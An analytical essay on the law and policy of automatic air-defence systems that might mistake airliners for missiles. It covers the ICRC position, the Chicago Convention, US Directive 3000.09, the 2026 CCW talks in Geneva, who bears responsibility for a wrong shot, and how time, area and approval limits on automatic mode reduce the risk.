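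The ICRC still wants the ban it proposed in 2021 on weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It warns that opaque machine learning could make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, and gives the example of software that keeps changing after activation. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a network with fixed weights, whose developers may be able to measure how often errors occur under stated conditions even if they cannot explain a particular error. That depends on how much explanation is "sufficient", which supporters and critics of explainability already disagree about.

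Civil aircraft have further protection under Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. States adopted the article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. It requires them not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight and not to endanger the people on board when intercepting one. It preserves states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defence.

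The article contains no explicit exception for mistakes, but a government could argue that a crew aiming at what it believes is a missile is not using weapons "against" an airliner. Governments could also cite another article of the convention, which preserves the freedom of action of states at war.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That judgement may consist of deciding when to enable automatic mode and against which targets, so a person need not approve every shot.

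Senior officials must generally approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts certain supervised systems from this review, including those used for local defence of crewed ships and bases against sudden or saturation attacks. It also prohibits a semi-autonomous weapon that loses communications from selecting new targets by itself. The word "appropriate" lets the Army treat aircraft and missiles differently, as it should, but also lets officials decide that very little judgement is appropriate.

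The publicly known changes of 2026 affect policies around the directive but not its wording. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions, which determine what systems it covers, needed an update. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes supervised weapons that can select and engage targets after activation, so it covers a Patriot battery in automatic mode. British doctrine of 2011 and 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent, which no known air-defence system does.

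The directive is departmental policy, not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive the directive's reviews. That is an inference from the board's mandate, and no such waiver is publicly known. The board could not waive a law. Bode and Watts cite a 1987 statute that they say bars anti-missile systems such as Patriot from firing without an "affirmative human decision". However, its text covers only command systems for strategic defence against missiles in the boost and post-boost phases, soon after launch, and Patriot intercepts missiles near the end of their flight.

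### The 2026 negotiations in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had agreed on elements of possible rules but not on whether they should be binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

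The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft the group was considering in August. The draft would have prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also called for human judgement and control, tests in realistic and varied conditions, and weapons whose operation is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

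The ICRC objected that the draft had lost an earlier restriction to "military objectives by nature". The term covers objects such as missiles, tanks and warships, but not a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed. The restriction would permit automatic fire at missiles but not at an airliner carrying enemy troops. It would not protect the late airliner from a classifier that mistook it for a missile, because the commander had already authorised fire only at missiles. The rules on testing and on keeping civilians out of the area matter more for protecting against that mistake.

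The convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention's consensus rule allows a single state to block a proposal.

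Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in October in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Until states agree on further rules, existing law and each country's own policy govern automatic air defence.

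### Responsibility for a wrong automatic shot

Suppose that at 02:40 an air-defence battery's neural network gives a delayed airliner a score of 0.94 for "missile", and the system shoots it down. The airport is open, and the operator has six seconds to stop the launch.

The state is the easiest party to hold to account, because under international law it is responsible for the acts of its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization found that Russia had breached its obligations under international air law in the case of Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which a Buk missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Russia denies responsibility and has appealed to the International Court of Justice.

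A state can compensate victims' families without being able to explain the error. The United States paid the families of those killed on Iran Air 655 although nobody could explain the false report that the aircraft was descending. But a state that cannot explain why its network classified an airliner as a missile cannot credibly promise that it has fixed the fault.

The commander's responsibility depends mainly on what he knew, or could have found out, at 01:50. If he enabled automatic fire beside an open airport without asking about late departures, he probably failed to take feasible precautions. He is much less likely to be guilty of a war crime, because war crimes usually require intent and he expected the system to fire only at missiles. National military law may still punish him for negligence.

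After a first unexplained error, the commander can argue in his defence that nobody could have foreseen it. That argument is weaker if he enables the same software again near civil traffic, because he now knows that it can mistake an airliner for a missile and that nobody knows under what conditions it does so.

It would be unfair to blame the operator for not using a veto he had no practical chance to use. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system he had little control over. Bode and Watts similarly argue that verdicts of "human error" draw attention away from the automation. The operator is more likely to be blamed when the error is unexplained, because an inquiry can question him but not the network. To judge him fairly, investigators need to know what his screen showed during those six seconds and whether his training had covered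 such a case.

Developers have strong protection in American courts. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, holding that the companies owed no duty of care to people against whom the military directed force in authorised combat.

The armed force could still make a claim under its contract, but an unexplained error would make that claim harder to prove. It could point to a bad criterion in a system of written rules, but with a network it could show only that the classifier was wrong once, as every classifier sometimes is. It would do better to ask what the developer tested and disclosed. If the developer warned that its tests had included no late departures, much of the responsibility passes to the people who used the system beside an airport anyway,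 but if it concealed the gap, the developer remains responsible.

People chose the training data, approved the tests and enabled autonomous firing, and an inquiry can examine each choice. *Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, therefore goes too far for this case when it argues that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The greater danger is that everyone can plausibly blame someone else. A state can reduce that danger by recording before deployment who accepted the known error rate, who judged the airspace suitable and who must suspend the system after a wrong shot.

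### Limits on automatic mode

| Limit | How it protects airliners | How it can fail | Cost to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of target | Excludes tracks labelled as aircraft | The system labels an airliner a missile | Little, if the permitted classes match the attack |
| Area | Keeps automatic fire away from airports and air routes | Flights divert; a misaligned radar gives a false position | The enemy can attack through the excluded area |
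| Duration | Exposes fewer flights to a possible error | The attack and a late departure coincide | The mode may be off when a surprise attack starts |
| Human approval for aircraft | Gives someone time to consult other evidence | The operator approves without checking | Slower fire at hostile aircraft |
| Preserved logs | Help investigators prevent a repetition | The records are incomplete or lost | Storage and some extra equipment |

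Duration is the easiest of these limits to quantify. Suppose 12 airliners an hour cross the sector and the system mislabels one in 2,000 as a missile. During the commander's two-hour window, 24 airliners pass, so the expected number of wrong shots is 24 ÷ 2,000, or 0.012. If he leaves the mode on for 30 days, 8,640 airliners pass and the expected number rises to about 4.3. If satellite warnings let him enable the mode for only ten minutes, two airliners pass and the expected number falls to 0.001. The error rate may well be higher during an attack, but a shorter window still exposes fewer flights.

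Restricting the area can reduce the risk further. If the permitted part of the sector contains only a tenth of the traffic, the expected number of wrong shots falls to a tenth, provided that the classifier is no more likely to misidentify flights there. This limit suits a ship in open water. A battery defending a city can't exclude the traffic around its airport, so it depends more on time limits and human approval.

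Limiting automatic fire to certain classes of target is a weak safeguard if it relies on the network's own classification, which may be wrong. A limit based on measured speed is safer, but a person would still have to approve firing at many cruise missiles. In a dense raid, the commander could lift that requirement for a few minutes after confirming that the nearby airspace was clear of friendly and civilian aircraft.

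An operator's approval alone is a weak safeguard against mistaken firing, since the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado made its own decision to fire. If a track might be an aircraft and the measured deadline allows, the rule should therefore require the operator to consult at least one source that does not depend on the classifier, such as the civil flight list.

After an air defence system shoots down an airliner, its logs may help prevent another such loss. They should record the network's inputs, version and scores, the operator's display, and every change of mode, including who ordered it. No captain would accept a system that stopped firing during an attack because its recorder had failed, so an armed force has to enforce this requirement beforehand, by refusing to put a system into service unless it has a tested recorder and keeps a second copy of its data elsewhere.
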